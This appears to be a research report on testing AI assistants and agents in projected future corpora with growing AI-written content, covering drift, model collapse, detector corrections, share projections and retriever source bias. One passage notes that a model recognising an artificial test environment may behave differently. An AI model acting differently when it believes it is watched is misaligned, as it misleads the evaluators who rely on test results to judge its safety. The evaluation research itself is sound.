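# Evaluating AI models in projected future environments saturated with machine-generated content

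## Why test a model in an environment that does not exist yet

A projected environment is a collection of documents, a search index or a body of code that researchers build to resemble what an AI model will encounter at a stated future date. They run the model in it and score the results before that date. Researchers use this method because people and companies now publish large amounts of AI-written text and code, which other AI systems read when they answer questions or edit software. Most tests of AI models use today's material, but the models may stay in service for months or years.

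Suppose a health charity approves an AI assistant in December 2026. A user asks whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with a common blood-pressure drug, and the assistant searches the web and answers using ten pages, eight of them written by people. In December 2028 another user asks the same question. The model has not changed, but AI systems wrote five of the ten pages it now reads. Those five might be clearer than the pages they replaced and improve the answer, or they might all paraphrase one mistaken article, so that a single source looks like five that agree. The charity cannot tell from its 2026 test results which to expect.

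It is plausible to assume that half the sources a model sees will be AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) classed 42.7% of ChatGPT's references in June 2026 as AI-generated, though most of their questions were "best X" comparisons. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found a lower share, about 16%, among the sources that AI search engines cited.

The pages available to the assistant form a corpus, or collection of documents. Reading the whole corpus for every question would take too long, so a search engine keeps an index, a lookup structure built in advance that records what each document contains. The retriever picks documents from the index in response to a query and ranks them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software places the top-ranked documents in the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them and from what it learned in training. An agent is a model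 that works through a task in several steps with tools. It may run its own searches, open files or change code. For a coding agent, the environment is mainly the repository, which stores the files of a software project.

Drift is change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, and the resulting change in its behaviour. It can happen quickly. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked the pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited over 90 days, and measured how much of the variation in citation among pages of the same website carried over from one fortnight to another. Within a fortnight, 63–67% of that variation was repeatable. Between fortnights ten weeks apart, the shared portion was 14% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and zero for Perplexity. The engines write new searches for every answer, and the results of those searches change over weeks. AI-written pages are being added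 to results that were already changing.

### A score belongs to a model and an environment together

Write S(M, E) for the score of model M in environment E, with the questions and the scoring rule held fixed. A test before release measures S(M, E today). The charity's users in 2028 depend on S(M, E later), which nobody can measure yet. A projected environment supplies an estimate of it, S(M, E projected), and the estimate is worth its cost only if it lands closer to the truth than today's score does:

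|S(M, E projected) − S(M, E later)| < |S(M, E today) − S(M, E later)|

The right-hand side is the error the charity makes by assuming that nothing will change. That assumption is harder to improve on than it sounds, as a related forecasting exercise at OpenAI shows. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were more accurate than assuming each rate would stay at its previous level in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Where a rate had moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, however, the forecasts were more accurate in 8 cases out of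 11. That study mainly changed the model, while here the environment changes, but in both cases forecasting is worth the effort when there is a real change to forecast.

There is some evidence that a deployed model's behaviour changes over time. In the same data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and its successor. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation cannot be attributed entirely to changes in what users asked.

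The choice of S matters as much as the choice of E. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the retriever and the answering model fixed and added AI-written articles to the documents available for each of 1,000 questions. When these articles made up half of the available documents, they filled 68–76% of the top ten search results, depending on the retriever. Answer accuracy barely changed, going from about 68% to 69–71%. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would have reported little drift, even though most of the evidence behind the answers was now AI-written.

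### Model collapse is a different problem

Much of the public worry about AI-written content concerns model collapse, which happens in training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next, so that later models "mis-perceive reality". In early model collapse, a model loses rare cases in the tails of the distribution, and by late model collapse its output has narrowed until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

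Druck and Smith illustrate the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and you reweight the die to match those rolls, the 2 has a probability of zero and can never return. Each further round of rolling and reweighting can lose another face. Language is like a die with an enormous number of faces, most of them rare. In a sample of N items, anything with a probability below 1/N turns up less than once on average.

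Shumailov and colleagues tested how repeated training on model-generated text affects OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It started at 34 and worsened by about 20 to 28 points in later generations when they used none of the original text after the first generation. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

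That difference is central to a dispute over how alarming the result is. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the term, some of them in conflict, across 28 papers. They object that many of the dramatic results assume developers delete all their data after each generation and train only on the last model's output, which no leading laboratory has reason to do, though they take the loss of rare data seriously. Later work supports both points. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, note that keeping real data bounds the error, and their experiments show that models trained on one another's output can pick up knowledge missing from their own data while also growing more alike.

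None of this happens in the charity's case. The assistant's weights, the numerical values that training sets, are the same in 2028 as in 2026. In the notation, model collapse is a change in M, while the charity's problem is a change in E with M held fixed. A developer can largely prevent model collapse by keeping its old human-written data, but neither the developer nor the charity controls what the web will contain in 2028. Model collapse also requires at least one new round of training, whereas a changed index can affect the next answer. And as Druck and Smith point out, an answer in RAG relies on a handful of documents, so a few pages can have an influence they would never have in a training set the size of the internet.

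People confuse the two partly because their symptoms can look alike. Druck and Smith gave models articles written from the models' own earlier answers, without changing the models' weights. In most of their simulations, the answers to a question became essentially the same, which this report calls answer collapse. Both changes may also happen together. If the charity upgrades in 2028 to a successor trained on the newer web, M and E will both have changed, and the charity won't be able to tell from a fall in the score alone which change caused it.

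### What behavioural tests can support

The safety argument for projected environments starts with how behavioural tests work. Evaluators give a model inputs, watch what it does, and infer what it will do with inputs they never tried. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three requirements for that inference: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent deployment inputs, and good results must reflect a general property of the model, not just that it has learned to pass the test.

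Evaluators can easily run enough prompts to detect common failures. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a run of 299 independent prompts would produce no harmful answers less than 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. A run with no harmful answers is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. Kaur stresses that a measured harm rate depends on how the evaluators sample, prompt and score, as well as on the model. Suppose the web of 2028 raises the assistant's rate of dangerous advice from 0.5% to 3%. Testing the assistant only on the web of 2026 would not reveal this increase, even with 299,000 prompts.

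Similar mismatches between testing and use already occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one of its examples, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

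Deployment also creates situations that testers could not have sampled beforehand. Once a model is in wide use, people publish articles built on its answers. The retriever may later return one of these articles, and the model may treat its own earlier words as outside evidence. Before release, no such articles exist, though there may be some built on the answers of the model's predecessors. Evaluators can write examples in advance and add them to a test index. This is the strongest reason to build a projected environment, since waiting for real examples means testing only after users have encountered them.

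A projected environment is still a sample of inputs that somebody chose, so it will not expose a failure that nobody thought to build in. It may also be easier to recognise as a test, since an index full of hurriedly generated pages could reveal that it is artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues found that a detector model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, against about 5% of real traffic.

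### Four approaches compared

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. A static benchmark never changes, while a refreshed benchmark periodically replaces its questions or corpus with newer real ones. The table compares both with monitoring after deployment and testing in a projected environment.

| Approach | Environment | What it estimates | When the result arrives | Main weakness |
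|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Fixed when the test was assembled | S(M, E then) | Before release | Grows stale |
| Refreshed benchmark | Recent and real | S(M, E today), at each refresh | Before release and at each refresh | Registers a change only after it has happened |
| Monitoring after deployment | The one users actually meet | S(M, E now), from real use | After release | Users meet the failures first |
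| Projected environment | Built for a stated future date | S(M, E later) | Before release | The projection may be wrong |

Monitoring has the most realistic inputs, but it is less mature than its place in safety plans suggests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards institute NIST, describes validated methods as nascent and lists detecting drift among the open difficulties. Part of the difficulty, as in the charity's case, is that real users' questions do not come with correct answers, so a slow decline in accuracy can go unnoticed.

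Testing a model in a projected environment is more useful the longer the model will stay in use. The OpenAI study covered four successive deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. A developer that replaces its models at that pace can test each new one in the current environment and may need to project only a few months ahead. An organisation that has validated one version for medical or legal work, or that runs downloadable weights on its own machines, keeps its model longer and so benefits more from projection.

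### Separate experiments, no standing programme

The method exists mostly as separate experiments in information retrieval and software engineering. No laboratory or standards body appears to run a programme that projects the future machine-generated fraction of a stated body of content (its synthetic share), builds a matching environment, and later checks the result.

OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest in rigor because its forecasts are checked against real outcomes after release, but it replays recent conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much a dated environment reduces forecast accuracy. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat,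 a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat also drew on a different group of users, so the age of the data explains only part of the gap.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions, most of them modelled on different eras of web design. The 231 task goals and the underlying data are identical across versions, so any change in an agent's score comes from the version alone. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version. The experiment varies layout and workflow, but not who wrote the content. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) does vary content. It generates miniature internets, with news sites, blogs and planted misinformation, to diagnose how search agents handle conflicting sources rather than to forecast the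 web's future.

Yu and colleagues come closest to the charity's case because they raise the AI-written share of the available documents from zero to 67% in 20 controlled steps. The steps are not tied to dates, so to turn them into a projection, an evaluator has to estimate which step the web will have reached by December 2028.

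## Estimating how much of the future environment will be machine-generated

Anyone who builds a projected environment has to decide what fraction of it should be AI-written. Published measurements for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to about 50%, largely because researchers measured fractions of different things.

The stock is everything that exists at a given moment, including old pages. The flow is the new content from some period. Exposure is what a model retrieves or reads. Suppose a health website holds 1,000 pages, all written by people, and adds 200 more over the next year, of which AI writes 100. AI then accounts for 50% of the flow and about 8% of the stock (100 of 1,200 pages). If an assistant then answers a question from ten of the site's pages and three of them are AI-written, the AI-written share of its exposure is 30%.

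### What researchers have measured

Most estimates rely on a detector, software that judges from patterns in the wording whether AI wrote a text. To measure how much AI text is already online, researchers usually use Common Crawl, a public archive built from repeated scans of billions of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 23.6% of the archive's pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

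Two other studies measured the AI share of newly published text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive's earliest copy of each sampled page and classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* put the share at about half of new English articles. Graphite is a marketing firm that works on search rankings, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Druck and Smith, who measured exposure through the pages ChatGPT cites, also work there.

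| Study | Fraction of what | Sample | Detector | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock: pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, with error correction | 23.6% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock: English pages | 10,000 pages from July 2026, out of 490,000 since 2021 | Open Pangram, no correction | 10% |
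| Bestvater and colleagues | Flow since November 2022: English pages | The recent pages in the same sample | Open Pangram, no correction | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow: newly archived English websites | 33 monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3, no correction | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | Flow: new English articles and list articles | 55,400 articles, January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 49.9% in early 2026 |
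| Druck and Smith | Exposure: pages ChatGPT cited for one set of questions | Two collections, January and June 2026 | GPTZero | 38.9%, then 42.7% |

Every row but the last relies at least partly on a Pangram detector, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. If the detector systematically misses some kind of AI writing, most of the studies will miss it too.

### Why the figures differ

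The two Pew figures show most clearly how the choice of denominator changes the estimate, since both come from one sample. Signs of AI appeared in 10% of all the pages but in over a third of the recent ones, which were a minority of the sample. If nearly all the flagged pages date from after ChatGPT's release, recent pages made up less than 30% of the sample, because 10% divided by a third is 30%.

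The two estimates of the stock are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English pages alone, more than three times Pew's 10%, though both teams sampled Common Crawl and ran Open Pangram, the free version of a commercial detector. One reason is that Visokay's team left out pages with little text. They calculate that without this filter the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19% of English pages, which closes most of the gap but not all of it. The teams also seem to have set up the detector differently. It flagged about 1% of Pew's .com pages from before 2022, when AI had written almost nothing on the web, and 5.2% of Visokay's.

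The gap between 35% and 50% of new content probably reflects the kind of page sampled. Graphite kept only pages that had a publication date and that its software recognised as articles or lists, which include much of what companies publish to attract search traffic. Dolezal and colleagues sampled websites of every kind and judged each page by its longest paragraph, provided that it had at least 100 words. Timing cannot explain the gap, since Graphite's share had already reached 49.6% in early 2025.

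What counts as AI-written varies as well. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article. Graphite counts an article as AI-written only if most of it is AI-written or AI-assisted. The detector GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of Graphite's articles as mixed, and another detector, Pangram, found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%. Mixed authorship may be rare, or the detectors may be poor at recognising it. Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

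### Exposure can be higher or lower than the stock

AI-written text is unevenly spread across the web, so how much of it a person or a model is exposed to depends on which sites the exposure comes from. Visokay's team grouped websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The score can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-scoring group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-scoring group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest-scoring groups together accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

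Across all snapshots, the most central group held an average of 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of total PageRank. Weighting the August 2026 estimates by PageRank instead of page count gives a synthetic share between 16% and 21%. Someone who clicks links at random would therefore encounter less AI text than the stock figure of 23.6% suggests.

ChatGPT cited much more machine-generated content in Druck and Smith's data, although the share depended heavily on the type of question. For questions that compare products, places or people, the synthetic share of the cited pages rose from 41.1% in January 2026 to 45.8% in June. For questions such as how to improve one's personal branding, it rose from 20.6% to 27.5%. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single factual answer, and the charity's users ask many of those.

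Earlier counts were lower. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reported Graphite's finding that AI had written 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The 42.7% figure covers only ChatGPT and a set of questions dominated by comparisons, so the difference between it and the 18% figure doesn't establish a trend. The count of about 16% across several AI search engines, mentioned in the previous section, is further evidence that exposure varies with the engine and the questions. Later experiments show that ranking can also push exposure well above the synthetic share of the index.

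### Correcting for detector error

A detector's sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the fraction of human-written pages that it leaves unflagged. If the true synthetic share is s, the detector will flag some real AI pages and some human ones:

flagged share = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for s gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

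true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.725 for Open Pangram on English text that AI had written in full. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, which makes its specificity 0.955. If it flags 27% of a new sample, correcting for both error rates gives (0.27 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1), or 0.225 / 0.68, which is about 33%. If it flags 10%, the corrected share is 0.055 / 0.68, or about 8%. False alarms and misses cancel out when the true share is about 14%. The raw count is too high below that level and too low above it, so a series of uncorrected counts will understate how fast the share has grown.

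Error rates must be measured on the same kind of page being studied. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, so an evaluator who applied the English-only rate to such pages would count a large amount of human text as AI-generated. On text in other languages, its sensitivity was only 0.363. This makes the denominator of the formula much smaller, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of nearly three points in the result.

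Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because every flag on a page from before 2022 is almost certainly a false alarm. Measuring sensitivity requires samples that researchers know to be AI-written, and the choice of samples can skew the result. When Visokay's team included texts from a collection used to train Open Pangram, the detector's measured sensitivity was 0.899 instead of 0.725. They calculate that using the higher figure would have understated the true share of AI-written text by roughly 20%.

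A detector's error rates may change as new models appear and the web changes, and no recent snapshot consists only of human writing. If the detector flags more pages in 2026, AI may have written more pages, or the detector may be wrongly flagging more human ones. Visokay's team assumed that the error rates shifted once, after 2021. Under that assumption, their estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% across many versions of their statistical model. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let specificity change continually, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore narrower than the real uncertainty.

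### Two projections to August 2028

The simplest projection starts from the synthetic share of the stock in August 2026, 23.6%, and continues the latest growth of 8.1 points a year. By August 2028 the share would be 23.6 + 16.2, or about 40%. A straight line is reasonable over a short period, but this one would pass 100% in early 2036.

A turnover model instead describes how new content gradually replaces old. Let s₀ be the synthetic share of the stock today, f the synthetic share of new content, and r the yearly rate at which new content replaces the stock. The share then changes at the rate r(f − s), which is fast when the stock is far below the flow and slows as it catches up. The solution is:

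s(t) = f − (f − s₀)e^(−rt)

If new content stays 50% synthetic and roughly a quarter of the stock turns over each year (r = 0.25), the synthetic share of the stock after two years is 0.50 − 0.264 × 0.607, or about 34%. The turnover rate is illustrative, and the 50% figure, from Graphite's count of English articles, is probably too high for the web as a whole.

Visokay's growth rates imply that the share was about 10.9% in January 2025. As a rough check on the model, starting from that share with the same f and r gives 23.6% for August 2026, which matches Visokay's estimate. Some of that agreement is luck, because the model does worse on the preceding two years. A rough reading of Graphite's figures is that new content was about 35% synthetic on average between February 2023 and January 2025. With that average, the model predicts a share of about 15% at the end of the period instead of 10.9%.

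The next table shows how much the projection for August 2028 depends on the two inputs. The values of f correspond to the estimate by Dolezal and colleagues, Graphite's estimate, and a further rise beyond both.

| Synthetic share of new content | r = 0.10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 26% | 28% | 31% |
| 50% | 28% | 34% | 40% |
| 65% | 31% | 40% | 50% |

The straight-line estimate of 40% appears twice in this table. An evaluator who prefers it implicitly assumes either that AI's share of new content will jump to about 65% or that pages will turn over twice as fast as in the central case.

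The most important open question for these projections is whether the flow has stopped rising. According to Graphite, AI wrote 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, but the share has stayed between about 49% and 51% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers held back after finding that AI articles do badly in search. This is plausible but untested, and growth could resume if search engines or AI assistants began to favour such articles. Even if the flow stays flat, under the turnover model AI's share of the stock keeps rising as long as it is below AI's share of new content.

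### The forecast of 90% by 2026

A much bolder forecast has circulated for years. Axios, for example, wrote that a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, had estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The report, *Facing reality?*, is about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Harrison's news article about the report, *Experts*, quotes the original sentence, which attributes to unnamed experts the view that, by 2026, "as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetically generated".

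That wording gives an upper limit and a possibility. The headline of Harrison's article changed "may" to "will", and Axios's summary dropped "as much as". The report also defined synthetic media to include anything "manipulated using artificial intelligence", which could include a retouched photograph. Counts of AI-written text therefore cannot show whether the forecast was right about images and video.

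The 90% forecast was far too high for text. In 2026 the synthetic share was about 24% of the stock of web text, about half of new English articles, and 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited for a set of questions that favoured AI-written sources. A 90% synthetic index built to represent the web of August 2026 would have overstated the share of the stock by 66 points. Assuming in January 2025 that the share would stay the same would have produced an error of about 13 points, and assuming that the growth of the previous two years would continue would have produced an error of between 5 and 6. A true hindcast would be less favourable to these two methods, because it could not use the estimates of the 2025 share that researchers made only in 2026.

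### AI-written code

For a coding agent, the relevant share is that of AI-written code in its repository. The fraction of projects in which AI agents have done anything can be much larger than the fraction of the work they have done. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 489 popular Python projects. They chose projects in which at least one of five coding agents had submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. All of the projects therefore had agent activity, but agents had submitted only 9,428 of the 220,612 pull requests collected, or about 4%.

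The fraction also varied by agent. OpenAI's Codex submitted 6.7% of the pull requests in the projects where it was active, while Anthropic's Claude Code submitted 0.4% in the projects where it was active. Maintainers accepted 77% of the agents' pull requests overall.

The 4% figure has errors in both directions when used for a projection. It is too high for software in general, because the researchers selected projects that were already using agents. But they identified an agent's work by its label, such as a branch name or a line crediting Claude as co-author, so they counted code pasted from a chatbot or accepted from automatic completion as human. The data also stop in November 2025, when Codex had been available for only six months, so 4% is better treated as a lower bound for late 2025 than as an estimate for 2026.

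Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted pull requests, which may change one line or several thousand, so their figure isn't a share of code either. It also covers only new contributions, and the existing code in a ten-year-old repository will contain much less agent-written work. For a particular project, an evaluator can improve on any published average by measuring both new and existing code directly, at least for work labeled as an agent's, because the version history records when each line last changed and under whose name.

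### Choosing a range of scenarios

A single share for the whole web is a poor guide to any particular index. The next table projects recent growth forward in a straight line for each group on which Visokay and colleagues give enough data. The growth rate is the average since early 2024 for .com, .edu and .gov sites, and since January 2025 for the other rows.

| Pages | August 2026 | Growth per year | August 2028 on a straight line |
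|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.6% | 8.1 points | 40% |
| English only | 32.8% | 10.8 points | 54% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 9.2 points | 39% |
| No English | 17.0% | 4.8 points | 27% |
| .com sites | 29.5% | 9.2 points | 48% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 9% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% | 1.3 points | 8% |

The differences between types of site remained when Visokay's team gave every type the same mix of languages, page lengths and centrality, with .com falling only to 26.4% and .gov rising only to 7.5%. Pew's uncorrected counts for early 2026 show the same pattern at a lower level, with 9.4% for .com, 4.6% for .org and around 1% for .edu and .gov. Longer pages were also more likely to contain AI text. The share was 30.2% among pages with 300 words or more, about twice that of shorter pages, so an estimate for an index of long articles should start from a higher share than one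 for an index of short notices.

The estimate for pages without English is the least certain, because the detector misses most AI text in other languages and the available test samples cover only some of them. The estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across the versions of the model in which the detector's error rates could shift. It is also an average over languages that may differ widely, so an evaluator working in Swahili or Japanese would do better to test a detector on pre-2022 pages in that language than to use this average.

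The straight line for English-only pages ends above 50%, which the turnover model allows only if AI's share of new content rises above its present level. If that share stays at 50% and r is 0.25, the model gives about 40% for English. Sensible scenarios for an English index might therefore be 33% (no change), 40% (a constant AI share of new content) and 54% (continued growth). The no-change scenario is worth keeping because it lets the evaluator separate the effect of the synthetic share from the effects of anything else they changed when building the environment.

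The health charity could narrow this further by listing the sites its assistant consults. If half of the pages came from .gov sites and half from .com sites, the index would be about 18% synthetic in 2026 and 28% in August 2028 on the straight-line projection, well below the 40% for the web as a whole. The charity might then add one version with a much higher share, such as the 67% at which Yu and colleagues ended their experiment. It should label that version as a stress test rather than a forecast.

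These shares describe what goes into the index. If the charity skips the search step and hands pages directly to the model, it needs shares of exposure. The measurements of 16%, 27.5% and 42.7% are better starting points for that, though none comes from medical questions. The charity could run a few hundred of its users' real questions through the assistant today, apply a detector to the pages it retrieves, and correct the count using the detector's error rates on older health pages. Repeating this every few months would show how fast the assistant's exposure is changing, which can't be learned from the Common Crawl or Graphite data.

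## Choosing what the machine-generated content is like

The synthetic share of an index specifies how many of its documents are AI-written, but not which model wrote them, what instructions and sources the model had, or how accurate and varied the documents are. An experiment on Danish news found that these choices can reverse the effect of adding AI text.

*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025) grouped 104,761 news articles from 2022 by topic, then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of them with AI rewrites of other articles on the same topic. The study measured variety by comparing the articles' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. Before any replacement, the average similarity within a topic was 0.838, partly because many outlets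 reuse copy from one news agency. In a second version of the collection, which excluded the agency-based articles, it was 0.762.

Rewriting single articles with each of three language models made the first collection more varied and the second less varied. The likely reason is that the rewrites differed from the agency copy in the first collection, which was uniform, but were fairly standardised themselves and so less diverse than the articles they replaced in the second.

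The rewriting instructions also affected how similar the articles were. In the more uniform collection, replacing half of the articles with DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites lowered average similarity by 0.046 when the prompt asked for a news-agency summary, but changed it by only 0.001 when the prompt asked for minimal edits. In the more varied collection, the summaries raised similarity by 0.012 and the minimal edits raised it by 0.065. An evaluator who replaced half of a news index with AI text could therefore report that AI text makes the index more or less diverse, depending on the prompt and the articles already in the index.

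### Generator, sources and purpose

All three models changed similarity in the same direction but by different amounts. At a 10% share of articles, the gap in similarity between AI and human articles was about twice as large for DeepSeek-V3.2 as for GPT-4o. On average, GPT-4o's articles were shorter than the journalists' and DeepSeek's were longer.

The source material given to the model affects how much information survives. Rewrites of a single article left out 24–30% of its names, and articles combining two sources left out 34–38%. To see whether people do the same, Johansen and Baumann gave DeepSeek 1,700 agency articles that journalists had already adapted. The model dropped 25.4% of the names, while the journalists dropped 11.8%. The gap was smaller for numbers, with the model dropping 14.8% and the journalists 11.3%. The conditions that increased variety the most also tended to lose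 the most names and numbers, so a more diverse index may be less informative. On a health page, the missing items could be drug names and doses.

Evaluators also have to choose whether AI writes the content or only assists. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) compared argumentative essays by people who wrote alone, who led the writing with AI help, or who let AI lead. The AI-led essays were less diverse than those in either of the other groups. An index full of AI drafts is therefore a poor model of a future in which most publishers use AI to polish their own writing.

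The evaluator must also decide what the AI pages are for. Some explain a subject, some sell something, and a few set out to deceive. Yu and colleagues prepared separate pools of commercial and misleading articles. Pages that explain or sell are the better default because Dolezal and colleagues argue that economic incentives explain most of the growth in AI text online. Misleading pages belong in a labelled stress test unless the evaluator has evidence of how common they are.

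### What real AI text is like

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text against their monthly samples of new websites. For each belief, they chose a measurable property and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text in a month's sample.

| Property of the month's websites | How they measured it | Correlation with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | Embeddings of pairs of pages | 0.47 (significant) |
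| Positive tone | Automatic sentiment classifier | 0.56 (significant) |
| Factual errors | People checked claims taken from the pages | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Uniform style | Three-character sequences that pages share | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Outgoing links | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Wordiness | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 (not significant) |

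They compared the two kinds of site directly and found that AI sites were 33% more alike in meaning than human ones, and that their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. Both similarity scores were very low (0.070 for AI sites and 0.053 for human ones), as expected for random websites on unrelated subjects. The similarity measure mixes wording with subject matter, so AI sites may be more alike partly because more of them cover the same commercial topics.

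The study found no significant link between AI text and factual errors, which is weak evidence that AI text is as accurate as human text. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But the result gives an evaluator no reason to fill a projected index with errors by default. It would be sensible to start with the same error rate for AI and human pages, then build a second version with a higher rate for AI pages.

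Stylistic features are easier to count. Bestvater and colleagues looked at pages published since ChatGPT's release and tracked four features that AI models use more than people do. One is "AI vocabulary", a list of words such as "delve" and "tapestry". Another is "negative parallelism", the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y".

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
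|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

These counts suggest that AI text itself has been changing. If human pages use a feature at rate h, AI pages use it at rate a, and AI writes a share s of the words, then the overall rate is h + s(a − h). As long as h and a stay fixed, a rise in s must raise the overall rate of every feature that AI uses more than humans do. But between late 2025 and early 2026, em dashes rose by 30% while AI vocabulary fell by 8%. Either the models changed, or people began to remove the best-known signs of AI writing, or human habits shifted. Text from a 2024 generator would probably have the wrong mix of these features for 2026.

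### Source bias and the choice of retriever

An AI-written page affects an answer only if the retriever picks it, and some retrievers rank AI text above human text of equal relevance, a tendency called source bias. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, 2023) coined the term and presented the bias as a general trait of neural retrievers, which compare embeddings of the query and the document. A 2024 workshop version suggested that AI text is easier to match to a query because it has "more focused semantics with less noise". *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) offered another explanation, that these retrievers overrate predictable (low-perplexity) text.

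The early studies tested fully trained retrievers, most of them trained on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft dataset of search queries and passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after such training. They mixed human passages with rewrites by Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and scored how highly each retriever ranked the relevant passages from each source. The next table gives their results for one retriever, Contriever, on two test sets. Each figure is the human score minus the AI score, as a percentage of the average of the two, so a negative figure means that AI text did better.

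| What Contriever had learned from | SciFact (scientific claims) | NQ320K (general questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
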